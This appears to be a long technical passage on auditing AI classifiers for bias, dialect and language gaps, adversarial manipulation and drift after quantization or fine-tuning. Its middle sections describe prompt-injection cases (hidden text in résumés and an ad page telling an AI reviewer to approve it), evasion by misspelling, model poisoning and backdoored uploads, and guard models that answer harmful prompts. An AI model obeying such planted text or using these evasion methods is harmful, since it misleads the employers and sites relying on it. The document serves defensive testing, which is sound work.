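Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in four commercial embedding models in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*. When they changed the name on a top-five résumé to one associated with another race or gender, the résumé fell out of the top five 45.75% of the time on average. But changing it to another name from the same group had a very similar effect. For one model, mistral-embed, replacing line breaks with spaces removed 72.76% of résumés from the top five.

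Those controls suggest that much of what looks like bias is general instability. Not all of it is, because random reactions should be about equally strong in both directions. With mistral-embed, changing a man's name to a woman's pushed a résumé out of the top five 63.28% of the time, compared with 27.93% for the reverse change. Losing an interview harms an applicant equally whether the cause is bias or a line break. The distinction matters to the employer because standardising the layout might reduce the instability but would not remove a preference for men's names.

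In *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, Kong (2026) reached a similar conclusion about ColBERTv2, a search model based on BERT. Swapping names changed its scores by 11.4% on average, compared with 13.7% for invented strings and only 1.5% for changes to numbers. Each condition had only five word pairs, and replacing a name with an invented string also removes a recognisable name. The controls therefore don't prove that the model is unbiased, but they make it hard to attribute the whole effect of the name swaps to race or gender.

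A ranking model's size doesn't indicate how fair it is. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) tests embedding models on invented freelancer profiles, including 669 copies that differ from the originals only in grammatical signs of gender. In languages that mark gender in nouns and adjectives, models of similar size differed markedly in how much these changes affected them. Some models were both accurate and stable, so an employer may not have to give up accuracy for fairness.

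### Dialect

Research on dialect bias in abuse filters goes back to at least 2019. That year, according to the review in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Also in 2019, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five datasets and found racial bias in all of them.

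Biased labels in the test set can hide a filter's bias. A 2022 study found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Suppose such annotators label the test set and mark half of the 6,930 wrongly removed dialect comments as abusive. The group's measured false positive rate then falls from 1.4% to about 0.7%, although the filter hasn't changed. The site needs annotators who know the dialect to label these comments.

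Current filters can err in either direction. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the safety filters of image generators on five varieties of English: African American, Chicano, Singaporean, Indian and Jamaican. One open text filter, NSFW-T, flagged too many harmless prompts in dialect, while OpenAI's moderation service missed toxic ones. The OpenAI service also missed toxic prompts in a small test with two other language pairs. A site that compared only false positive rates could conclude that such a filter works well for dialect speakers, even though it leaves up more of the abuse written in their dialect.

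Dialect also affects reward models, which score a chat model's answers during training. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on matched texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. The models were about 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences on the African American Language texts, and often gave those texts lower scores. A chat model trained on such scores may learn the same preference and apply it if it is later used to judge comments.

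### Languages

Jev's accuracy varies widely between languages. Deußer and colleagues asked it whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right 90.5% of the time in English and 82.7% in French, but only 33.8% to 70.3% in 16 African languages. With three options, random guessing would get about 33%. Accuracy was generally higher on a reading test in 122 language varieties, with a median of 91.1% and at least 90% in 71 of them. The lowest figure was 37.4%, for Nigerian Fulfulde.

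Jev's probabilities are too poorly calibrated to reveal this reliably. On the sentence pairs, the expected calibration error was 0.165, about six times Jev's overall figure for multiple-choice questions, so a threshold that works in English may let through many more mistakes in Hausa or Zulu.

A single confidence threshold can treat languages unequally even when the model's answers are right. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages, to decision models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. The threshold for handling a request automatically was 0.9. In one example, OpenAI's model interpreted "hey siri what's the time" correctly in English, Swahili and Javanese, but its probability was 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese, so only the English request met the threshold.

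Among requests that a model interpreted correctly in both languages, the English version passed the threshold more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average. Overall, OpenAI's model passed 59% of the English requests, 36% of the Swahili ones and 27% of the Javanese ones. If comments passed at the same rates, a site that received 100,000 a day would send 64,000 to moderators if they were in Swahili, compared with 41,000 if they were in English. At 1,440 comments per moderator per shift, the site would need about 44 moderators who read Swahili, compared with 28 for English. With fewer moderators, abusive comments would wait longer in the queue.

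An ordinary calibration test can miss this gap. The calibration error of OpenAI's model in each language was within 1.8 points of its calibration error in English. A tester has to measure how many cases pass the threshold in each language and how many of those are wrong.

Yao and colleagues also tried several remedies:

- They set a separate threshold for each language, aiming for a 5% error rate among the requests handled automatically. English still had 17 to 19 points more of its requests handled, and about half of the thresholds exceeded the 5% target on new requests.
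- They translated every request into English first. This cut the gap on requests understood in both languages to between 0.8 and 1.4 points at the 0.9 threshold. With separate thresholds, English kept a lead of 6.7 to 13.7 points.
- They tried a small encoder fine-tuned on all 51 languages. Its gap was only 1.8 points, but up to 13.9% of the requests it handled in a language were wrong, compared with at most 8.2% for the decision models.

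Translation looks like the most practical remedy, but it may work less well for a comment filter because a slur or a veiled threat may not have an obvious English equivalent, as a request to play music does. The site would have to test the translator and the filter together on real abusive comments.

### What name swaps miss

Details other than a name can also reveal an applicant's race or gender. When Seshadri and colleagues changed clubs, awards and volunteer work to match the new name, the share of résumés that dropped out was 16.4 percentage points higher than with the name change alone for changes from White to Black, but only 2.9 points higher for changes from Black to White. In French, an applicant who writes "développeuse" instead of "développeur" reveals her gender even without a name.

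Addresses can work in the same way. Willison asked Jev the question "Good city?" about each city in the San Francisco Bay Area. Jev ranked Cupertino highest and East Palo Alto lowest. Cupertino is much richer, and the two cities have very different ethnic make-ups. A name-swap test keeps the address fixed, so it would not reveal a model that marks down applicants from East Palo Alto.

A model can also treat an explicit mention of race differently from an implied one. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier research in which language models were more positive about African Americans when a prompt stated their race, but judged them negatively when only their dialect implied it. The contrast was strongest in models trained with human feedback. Training a model to pass tests that use names and labels may therefore leave its reaction to dialect unchanged.

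Differences between groups also depend on the other text in the request. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models rated job ads from the point of view of an invented job seeker. When the ads contained subtly exclusionary language, the scores differed substantially by the job seeker's race and were lowest for Black job seekers. Differences between men and women of the same race were at most 0.16 points on a ten-point scale. An employer should run the test with its own ads rather than a single neutral one.

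A name-swap test doesn't measure whether the model makes good decisions. A model that gave every résumé the same score would pass. A model that gave too little credit for experience common in one group, such as part-time work, could also pass, because both copies of each résumé would be marked down equally. To find that problem, the employer has to compare error rates between groups of real applicants.

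### Testing without demographic data

Most news sites don't know their commenters' race or first language, and may not want to ask. They can use paired tests instead, in which speakers of a dialect rewrite harmless comments in that dialect without changing the meaning, and the site checks how often the filter's decision changes. However, the rewritten comments may be less natural than real ones, and the test doesn't measure how many people the problem affects.

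To estimate that, the site can use a second model to predict the dialect of each comment. This model's mistakes usually make the gap look smaller. Suppose it correctly labels 80% of the dialect comments and wrongly labels 5% of the others as dialect. The harmless comments labelled as dialect would then include 396,000 that are in the dialect and 222,750 that are not. The filter would wrongly remove 5,544 of the first group and 891 of the second, which is 1.04% of the two combined. It would wrongly remove 0.42% of the harmless comments not labelled as dialect, so the measured gap would be about 0.6 percentage points instead of the true 1.0.

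This calculation assumes that the two models' mistakes are unrelated. If both react to the same slang words, the gap could look larger than it is. The site can check by asking a few hundred volunteers to describe their own dialect and comparing their answers with the dialect model's predictions.

A site that doesn't know which groups to look for can use an embedding model to group its harmless comments into clusters of similar texts, then calculate the false positive rate in each cluster. People then read the comments in the clusters with the highest rates. This can uncover a group nobody had thought of, such as fans of a sport who greet each other with insults. The site should confirm any finding on new comments, because the worst of 100 clusters will look bad partly by chance.

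### When many employers use the same model

An applicant wrongly rejected by one employer can usually apply to another. If both employers use the same model with the same settings, the second application may fail for the same reason. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 5% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes were independent, the chance of all ten rejecting the same qualified applicant would be about 1 in 10 trillion. If they shared one model and sent it the same information, the chance would be 1 in 20. The average number of wrongful rejections would be the same in both cases, so no employer would notice anything unusual in its own error rate.

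In 2022, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed measuring this effect by dividing the share of people who fail everywhere by the share who would fail everywhere if the decisions were independent. If two employers each wrongly reject 5% of qualified applicants, and their decisions are independent, 0.25% would be rejected by both. If 2% are actually rejected by both, the measure is 8. In experiments on standard fairness datasets, Bommasani's group found that models trained on the same data reliably had more failures in common. Results for systems built on the same underlying model were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted it.

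Using different models may not fully solve the problem. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

Résumé-ranking models can still favour very different groups. In tests by Seshadri and colleagues, the group most often ranked top was White men with mistral-embed, for 72.73% of job posts, and White women with Cohere's model, for 48.05%. An applicant who does badly with one model may therefore do well with the other. Employers who share a model also write different job ads and set different thresholds, so the example's figure of 1 in 20 is an upper limit.

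An advantage of a shared model is that its developer can correct a fault for every employer at once. Finding the fault is harder, because each employer sees only its own applicants. The company that sells the screening service may be able to match a person's applications across employers and calculate Bommasani's measure from its own records.

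## Testing with inputs written to fool the model

The tests described so far assume that nobody is trying to influence the model. But spammers want their adverts to stay up, fraudsters want their payments to look ordinary, and job applicants want interviews. Sublime Security, which sells email protection, reports that the most common prompt injection it sees in email is meant to confuse AI systems that analyse messages. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advert for "military glasses" whose web page contained hidden text telling an AI ad reviewer to approve the advert. The team reported the page in December 2025 but knows of no confirmed case in which such text has fooled an AI reviewer in actual use.

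The best measurements of how often people submit such inputs come from hiring. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*. About 1% contained hidden text meant to influence the screening software, such as white words on a white background. At that rate, an employer with 2,000 applications a day would receive about 20 with such text. HRreview's *Jobseekers use hidden AI prompts to trick recruitment systems* reports that the staffing firm ManpowerGroup finds hidden text in about 10% of the résumés it scans. That figure may include accidental hidden text, which Zhang and colleagues tried to exclude.

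*Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026) reports that the number of résumés with hidden text rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. Part of the rise comes from hireEZ receiving more résumés, since the share with hidden text spiked in 2024 and then fell slightly. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not test whether the hidden text helped anyone get a job. Some applicants may have unknowingly used a template that already contained it.

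An unattended model is easy to attack because posting a comment is free and the writer sees within a second whether it stayed up. If the site uses an open-weight model, a spammer can download the same model, test thousands of versions of a comment in private and post only the one that works. Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, point out that nobody can centrally monitor this testing or quickly patch the copies already in use. A model rented over the internet is not much safer. With Jev, 100,000 attempts would cost less than a dollar, although the spammer would have to guess how the site words its question.

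### Kinds of manipulation

The simplest method is to change the spelling or wording of an insulting comment so that readers still understand the insult but the model gives it a lower score. This can work against any kind of text model.

Testers can also put instructions in the text that the model is judging. According to Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails*, one of the main causes of prompt injection is that a language model receives everything as one stream of text and does not distinguish between speakers. A generative judge therefore receives the site's question and the writer's comment in the same form. A fine-tuned encoder has not learned to follow instructions, but extra words can still change its score.

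More than 90% of the hidden texts that Zhang and colleagues found contained only data, such as lists of skills, so a detector that looks only for instructions would miss most of them. *ResumeShield* (2026) notes that invented qualifications can work more reliably than instructions, because many pipelines sort a résumé into fields before scoring it. It also cites experiments in which hidden self-promotion improved an applicant's ranking when the candidates were similarly qualified and few of them used it, but the advantage collapsed when many did.

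Someone can also tamper with the model before the site uses it. If the site retrains its filter on readers' reports, an organised group could report its opponents' harmless comments until the filter learns to remove them. Someone could upload an altered copy of a popular model under a similar name. Such a copy can pass every ordinary test and fail only on texts that contain a particular phrase. Model files in some older formats can also run hidden code on the computer that loads them.

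### Error rate under attack

The error rate under attack is the share of manipulated inputs that the model labels wrongly. The attacker wants a wrong label, not a harmful answer as in jailbreak tests of chat models. The rate means little without the attempt budget, the number of tries the tester allows for each input, because an input counts as an error if any try succeeds. A disguised insult that the model misses should count as an error only if readers can still understand it.

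Suppose each attempt to get an abusive comment past the filter has a 1% chance of success. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100).

| Success rate per attempt | 5 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

To keep the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts below 5%, the success rate per attempt has to be below about 1 in 2,000. By the rule of three, a tester would need nearly 6,000 attempts without a success to show this.

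Real attempts to fool a model are not independent. People learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed, but small variations on a bad idea tend to fail together. A classifier also normally gives the same text the same score every time, so a spammer who gets one message through can post thousands of copies of it. Testers should therefore report the error rate for several numbers of tries, such as 1, 10 and 100, and state whether the testers had a copy of the model to practise on.

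### The November 2026 audit of decision models

In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) audited seven open-weight decision models that work like Jev, six of which have 9 billion parameters or fewer. In one part of the audit, Delaunay added random noise to 450 texts, made up of sentence pairs and invented emergency-room notes, and compared those six models' answers before and after.

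Typos in 20% of the main words lowered accuracy by 3 to 11 percentage points and changed 6% to 16% of each model's answers. Adding an irrelevant sentence, or removing capitals and punctuation, changed accuracy by at most 4 points. The effect depended heavily on the text. Tev1-0.8B, a model from Together AI, changed 28% of its answers on one set of sentence pairs but only 3% on the medical notes, which contained several clues to the right answer. So a short comment with one misspelled insult is probably easier to get past a filter than a long abusive one.

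These typos were random. Someone who chose which words to misspell would probably cause more errors with fewer changes, so the results are better evidence about careless writers than about people trying to fool the model.

The audit also tested whether the models recognise prompt injections. It used 150 attacks and 150 harmless queries from Tensor Trust, a collection of texts that people wrote for an online game. Half of the harmless queries contained suspicious words such as "password".

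| Model | Parameters | Attacks caught at a threshold of 0.5 | Harmless queries flagged at 0.5 | Attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya-421M | 0.42 billion | 61% | 1.3% | 61% |
| Tev1-0.8B | 0.8 billion | 11% | 0.7% | 23% |
| d1-3B | 3 billion | 57% | 0% | 81% |
| Tev1-4B | 4 billion | 73% | 0% | 96% |
| Nimble-9B | 9 billion | 73% | 0% | 79% |
| Clef-Flash-9B | 9 billion | 82% | 0% | 99% |
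| Clef-27B | 27 billion | 96% | 0% | 99% |

Several of these models would do much better with a lower threshold, as would Jev, which caught only half of the injections in another dataset at a threshold of 0.5. However, the last column depends on very few cases, because a 1% false positive rate on 150 harmless queries means one or two false alarms. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and nobody adapted them to the models.

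A filter that correctly answers "Is this a prompt injection?" about an attack on another model could still let a planted instruction change its answer to "Is this comment abusive?" Delaunay cites S1-Evo, an attack method that learns from experience, as evidence that planted text can systematically change a decision model's answers. To check its own filter, the site can add instructions to comments with known labels and count how many decisions change.

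One failure came from the software around the model. Delaunay also tested Qwen3.5-4B, a generative model, with up to 2,048 tokens for reasoning before its answer. The model ran out of tokens on 63 queries, 59 of which were attacks, and the software treated a missing answer as "harmless". When the model finished, it was right 96.6% of the time, but the whole system caught only 55% of the attacks. A pipeline should retry queries the model doesn't finish or send them to a person, and the test should include such queries.

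### Guard models on new attacks

Guard models are classifiers that screen messages to or from a chat model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on 1,445 prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate. It was right on 91.0% of the prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of the 145 new ones written for the study. Young suggests that the model may have seen the public prompts in training, but can't prove it.

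The new prompts were also harder. Many presented a harmful request as ordinary business or research. In one, the writer claims to work for a vendor and asks how to access the company's vendor database. A guard model can hardly classify that request correctly without information about who sent it.

The mix of prompts exaggerates the drop for some of the other models. Only 10 of the new prompts were harmless, compared with more than a third of the public ones. The score of Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but it caught only 21.8% of harmful prompts overall, so it would have scored badly on any set that was nearly all harmful. The mix of prompts can't explain the result for Qwen3Guard, which caught 82.0% of harmful prompts overall.

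Two of the guard models sometimes answered a harmful prompt instead of classifying it. Nvidia's Nemotron-Safety-8B did so in 13.6% of its responses and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. The software then has no label to act on, as when a judge refuses to answer.

### Whether larger models are harder to fool

In Young's test, smaller models scored higher than larger ones from the same family. Llama Guard 3 1B was right 59.9% of the time and the 8B version 48.4%. But about two thirds of the prompts were harmful, which favours a model that flags more of everything, and the 1B version wrongly flagged 36% of the harmless prompts, compared with 3% for the 8B. If harmful and harmless prompts count equally, the scores are nearly equal, at 60.9% and 59.6%. Google's ShieldGemma-2B also scored 7.7 points higher than its 9B version, but its accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on how the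 instructions were worded, so the gap could easily disappear with different wording.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared reward models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from one family. The 3-billion model was generally the hardest to fool, but attacks that insert a sentence succeeded more often as size increased. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), however, found that larger image models were harder to fool, with each tenfold increase in parameters reducing the attack success rate by about 13 percentage points. Most of those attacks used random noise, shapes laid over the picture or unusual styles, and were not tailored to a particular model.

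Larger models did not always resist typos better in the audit, although Delaunay concludes that resistance improves steadily with size. Tev1-4B changed half as many answers as Tev1-0.8B, but the smallest model, Laya-421M, changed only 7.8%, fewer than d1-3B (13.6%) and Clef-Flash-9B (10.4%). Size may help more against accidental noise than against deliberate manipulation, but these studies differ too much to settle that. A site choosing a filter should compare the candidates on disguised comments from its own site.

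### The cost of a suspicious model

Developers often harden a classifier by training it on examples of attacks, which can make it flag harmless texts that resemble attacks. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested seven prompt-injection detectors for this problem. The best of the three they trained had an F1 score of 0.988 on ordinary test data, but it flagged 31.4% of 872 harmless prompts that mentioned security, instructions or similar topics, which were taken from public collections.

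A higher threshold would not have solved this, because most of the false alarms scored above 0.9. At every threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher, the detector still flagged at least 22.6% of these prompts on average. Shire and Kim then added harmless look-alikes to the training data. This nearly eliminated the false alarms on look-alikes they had written themselves, but many remained on the prompts from public collections.

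These results seem to conflict with Delaunay's, where the larger models flagged none of the harmless queries, but the texts and models were different. Shire and Kim's detectors were trained on thousands of injections, while the decision models had broader training. Two general safety classifiers in *PIDS-Bench* also raised fewer false alarms, at 15% and 18%, but missed more than half of the attacks.

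A tiny increase in false positives can cancel the benefit of hardening. Suppose 1,000 of the 50,000 abusive comments a day are disguised, and hardening lets the filter catch 400 more of them. The editors consider a wrongful removal four times as bad as a miss, so the gain disappears if the filter wrongly removes 100 more harmless comments a day. That would raise the false positive rate by only 0.002 percentage points, far too little to detect in a random sample of 30,000 comments. The site can instead run the old and new versions of the filter on a whole day's comments and have people label a sample of those where the decisions differ.

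### Running the test

1. Collect real attempts. Good sources are comments that moderators removed after the filter had passed them, and removed comments that the same account posted again with small changes. Have people confirm that the disguised versions are still abusive.
2. Sort the attempts by kind, and keep at least one kind out of all training and threshold-setting. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites research in which ordinary test splits overstated detectors' AUC by several points, compared with testing on a dataset left out entirely. Shire and Kim's detectors caught 97% to 99% of attacks with disguised characters, but those kinds of disguise were in the training data. One of the detectors caught at least 99% of new attacks phrased in medical, legal or financial language and only 43.5% of those phrased in programming language.
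3. Measure the error rate under attack at several attempt budgets, using the whole pipeline. A cleaning step that converts odd characters to standard ones may stop some disguises before they reach the model.
4. Repeat the test on harmless comments, including real ones that quote abuse, discuss it or use similar words.
5. Check where the model came from. Red Hat recommends treating data and model files as inputs to the software build, which a company should secure like its code. The site should download the model from the developer's own account, record the exact version, and compare the file's digital fingerprint, or hash, with one the developer has published. It should also choose a format that cannot run code. A matching hash shows that the file is the one the developer released, but not that the developer's training data was clean.
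6. Limit how often one account can resubmit similar text, and test whether the limit works.

### Limiting attempts or improving the model

Kingery reports that the résumé researchers are developing several defences. One could go further and argue that rules and attempt limits matter more than a robust model, and the arithmetic gives this some support. If each attempt has a 1% chance of fooling the model, allowing five attempts instead of 100 reduces the chance of at least one success from 63% to 4.9%. To achieve the same with 100 attempts, the model would have to be about 20 times harder to fool.

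Rules can also catch things that a text model can't detect. Zhang and colleagues built a detector that first looks for text in a résumé that is too small or faint for a person to read, then uses a language model to assess whether someone hid it deliberately. The detector works on hidden claims of invented skills as well as hidden instructions. General-purpose injection detectors did worse on the same task, partly because a few hidden words are easy to miss in a long résumé.

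An attempt limit does nothing against an applicant who needs only one try, or a spammer who practises on a private copy of the model. Someone with 20 accounts and five attempts on each still gets 100 attempts. Simple rules can also perform very poorly. Shire and Kim's list of suspicious phrases caught 3.5% of attacks and flagged 22.9% of harmless inputs that resembled them. Jaiswal and colleagues found that lightweight filters stopped straightforward attacks on small chat models, but long prompts with elaborate reasoning consistently got past them.

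The right balance depends on how much attackers can learn from each attempt. A comment filter shows its decision immediately, so limits on attempts help a lot. A résumé screen may give no answer for weeks, so the employer gains more from removing invisible text and choosing a model that is hard to fool. Limits also affect honest people. In the earlier example, the filter removes dialect speakers' harmless comments more often than other people's, so they would have to rewrite comments more often and would reach the limit sooner. The site should send comments past the limit to a moderator instead of blocking the writer.

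## Testing again after compression, fine-tuning or a new version

A test result describes one version of a model, and deployers often run a different one. Ferrara (2026) notes in *QuantiBias* that developers run their release tests on the full-precision model, while many users download a compressed copy. Altered copies are very common. Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight family, by mid-2026, with 180 to 210 new ones a day, according to Constellation Research. The third-largest source of derived models was Unsloth, a community account that publishes altered copies, so some models are derived from copies that had already been altered.

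### Quantization and decision flips

Quantization stores a model's parameters with fewer bits. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter, but only about 3.5 at 4 bits, which fits on a laptop. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, so software rounds each parameter to the nearest one. Each rounding error is small, but billions of them together shift the model's scores slightly.

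Accuracy scores often don't reveal how much compression has changed a model's answers. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compressed chat models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy mostly stayed within 2 percentage points of the original, but 5% or more of the answers could change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, changes they called "flips".

Gains and losses nearly cancel, even though a model that is mostly right has more right answers to lose, because rounding changes wrong answers more easily. Models tend to give those answers with lower confidence. In one 4-bit copy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, 8.5% of the right answers changed, compared with 14.9% of the wrong ones. A changed wrong answer has roughly a one in three chance of becoming right on a question with four options, and it always becomes right when there are only two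 labels, as in the comment filter.

*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) describes an almost perfect cancellation in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model working as a judge. Rounding to 4 bits changed 6.37% of its decisions, 96 for the better and 94 for the worse, so accuracy rose by 0.07 points. The paper also gives a formula for the chance that a decision flips:

P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

Here m is the distance between the original raw number and the point where the decision changes, σ is the typical size of the shift that rounding causes, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the comment filter's threshold is 0.8 and rounding typically shifts its raw number z by 0.2. Rounding then has a 50% chance of changing the decision on a comment exactly at the threshold. The chance is 16% for a comment that scored 0.83, about 2% at 0.86, and about 1 in 40,000 at 0.90.

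Real flips cluster near the threshold. Across 30 combinations of model and rounding method, at least 88.9% of flips happened where m was less than twice σ. But confident decisions can flip too. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) tested copies of Clef-Flash, one of the decision models in Delaunay's audit. One 4-bit copy flipped 11 of the 18,125 answers in which the original had been at least 90% confident, while the 8-bit copies flipped none of them. At the 4-bit copy's rate, 5 million confident decisions would include about 3,000 flips.

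The number of decisions that compression flips also depends on the texts. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) reports that in a small decision encoder, 0.5% of decisions changed at 8 bits, 5.4% at 4 bits and 15.3% at 3 bits. The same compression flipped more decisions on cases from public datasets, where 59% were close calls, than on cases similar to the encoder's training data, where 4% were. A site should therefore count flips on its own comments.

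### Effects of quantization on bias and safety

Quantization can make a model more or less biased. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters with 50 quantized copies. On two multiple-choice datasets, 13% to 14% of answers flipped even where the overall bias score did not change significantly. Biased answers about men became 18.6% more common in one copy, while biased answers about short people became 14.1% less common in a copy of a different model.

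Many of the overall effects were small. The 8-bit method significantly changed about 2% of the overall bias scores, compared with 9% to 13% for the 4-bit methods. On four datasets, including one about income and one about credit, the effect was negligible. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found more bias in generated text, but the effect was below 2% on measures based on the model's probabilities. Those probabilities are closer than generated text to what a classifier produces.

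But quantizing to 8 bits doesn't guarantee that a model stays fair. In the same paper, one 8-bit method widened a Llama model's gap between groups in favourable predictions from 6.1 to 13.8 points, while a 4-bit method narrowed it to 0.4. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) found that quantization typically improved scores on an English stereotype test but generally made models less safe on harmful requests in other languages, especially Korean. A site that tests its compressed filter only in English could miss this loss of safety.

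Compression can also weaken or strengthen the effects of safety training. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) compared three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters to their 4-bit copies. When given the first words of a harmful reply, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B continued it in 24.2% of cases, compared with 18.0% for the original. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. The third model showed no significant change.

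To find out why, Kaya altered the parameters of the first two models by random amounts as large as the rounding errors. On average, this had almost no effect, so the changes came from the particular pattern of rounding. Another popular 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, did not significantly change either model's rate. A deployer therefore can't use the number of bits to judge whether a copy is safe.

A compressed model's file name doesn't always give the true number of bits per parameter. Ferrara found that copies labelled "3-bit" stored 4.0 to 4.3. Those copies challenged stereotypes about as often as the originals, but at 2.8 bits or fewer, the share of answers that challenged stereotypes fell by 25 to 54 percentage points. Ferrara's models had 27 and 31 billion parameters, so a small model may break down at a different number of bits.

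### Distillation and fine-tuning

Distillation trains a small model (the student), such as DistilBERT, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (Shubham, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) explains why a student can match its teacher's accuracy but still be less truthful or ethical. The training texts cover only part of the teacher's behaviour, and a student with limited capacity favours the most common patterns. If 1 in 10,000 comments is a threat, a million random comments used to distil a comment filter will contain only about 100 threats.

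*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) found that student models generally agreed with their teacher models on familiar data but often diverged on unfamiliar data. A student could amplify bias that remained in the teacher, although some students did better than their teachers. The teacher's test results are therefore a poor substitute for testing the student.

Fine-tuning can undo earlier safety training even when all the new examples are harmless. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on ordinary questions and answers. Every model then complied with more harmful requests. Five runs that differed only in the random numbers used in training produced 1-billion-parameter models that complied with between 73% and 82% of the requests. A deployer who fine-tunes a model again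 should therefore test the new model, even if the data and settings haven't changed.

The damage seems to come mainly from unfamiliar material. When Fraser and colleagues replaced the human-written answers with the model's own, compliance rose much less.

Guard models may be fragile too. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three of them on 2,000 harmless instructions. IBM's Granite Guardian refused 85% of harmful prompts before the fine-tuning and none afterwards. It wrote off-topic text instead of complying, and software could not turn that text into a label. The test had only 20 prompts, so by the rule of three the true refusal rate could be as high as 15%. The training data were also general instructions, whereas a sensible deployer would adapt a guard model using labelled examples of harmful and harmless text.

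Fine-tuning on the right task can help a great deal. In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026), fine-tuning cut the calibration error of Kev, the open copy of Jev, from 0.255 to 0.059 on a safety dataset, and raised its AUC from 0.457, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.938. The deployer still has to choose a new threshold afterwards, because the old one was tuned to the old scores.

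### New versions and changes under the same name

A better model still gets some cases wrong that its predecessor got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examines five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points. On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved between 43 and 125, and the new versions failed 10 to 17 of those, or at least 8% in every update.

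Sheng and Lu looked for a warning sign that would identify such cases without correct labels, and found that no signal worked best everywhere. On multiple-choice questions, the new model's low confidence worked well only among questions the old model had answered correctly, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85 on one large test. Deployers rarely know which questions those are, and without that information the AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63.

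Adding a category is especially risky. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains that new categories narrow the margins between the existing ones, so the updated model is more likely to misclassify inputs that the old one got right. If the news site adds "spam" to its filter's labels, it should also retest the filter on threats and insults.

With a rented model, the deployer depends on the vendor to announce changes. Zhou and colleagues compared two versions of Jev on their bags of coloured tokens. The mean error of its multiple-choice probabilities fell from 0.210 in version 1.13 to 0.037 in version 1.14, while the yes/no error barely changed, from 0.034 to 0.030. Even though the new version is much more accurate on multiple-choice questions, a customer who had adjusted a multiple-choice threshold to offset the old errors would need a new one.

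Zhou and colleagues also retested nine commercial models about 11 days later, using the same questions and model names. Liquid AI's d1-ultra changed 6.5% of its threshold decisions, and the other eight changed between 0.2% and 3.1%. Ordinary variation between runs may explain much of d1-ultra's figure, because two later runs differed from each other in 4.2% of decisions. The researchers could not tell whether Liquid AI had changed the model or only the software that runs it, but the effect on a customer's decisions is the same either way.

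### Comparing two versions of the comment filter

Suppose the news site tests an old and a new version of its filter on the same 10,000 labelled comments. Each version gets 60 wrong, including 20 that both get wrong.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,900 | 40 |
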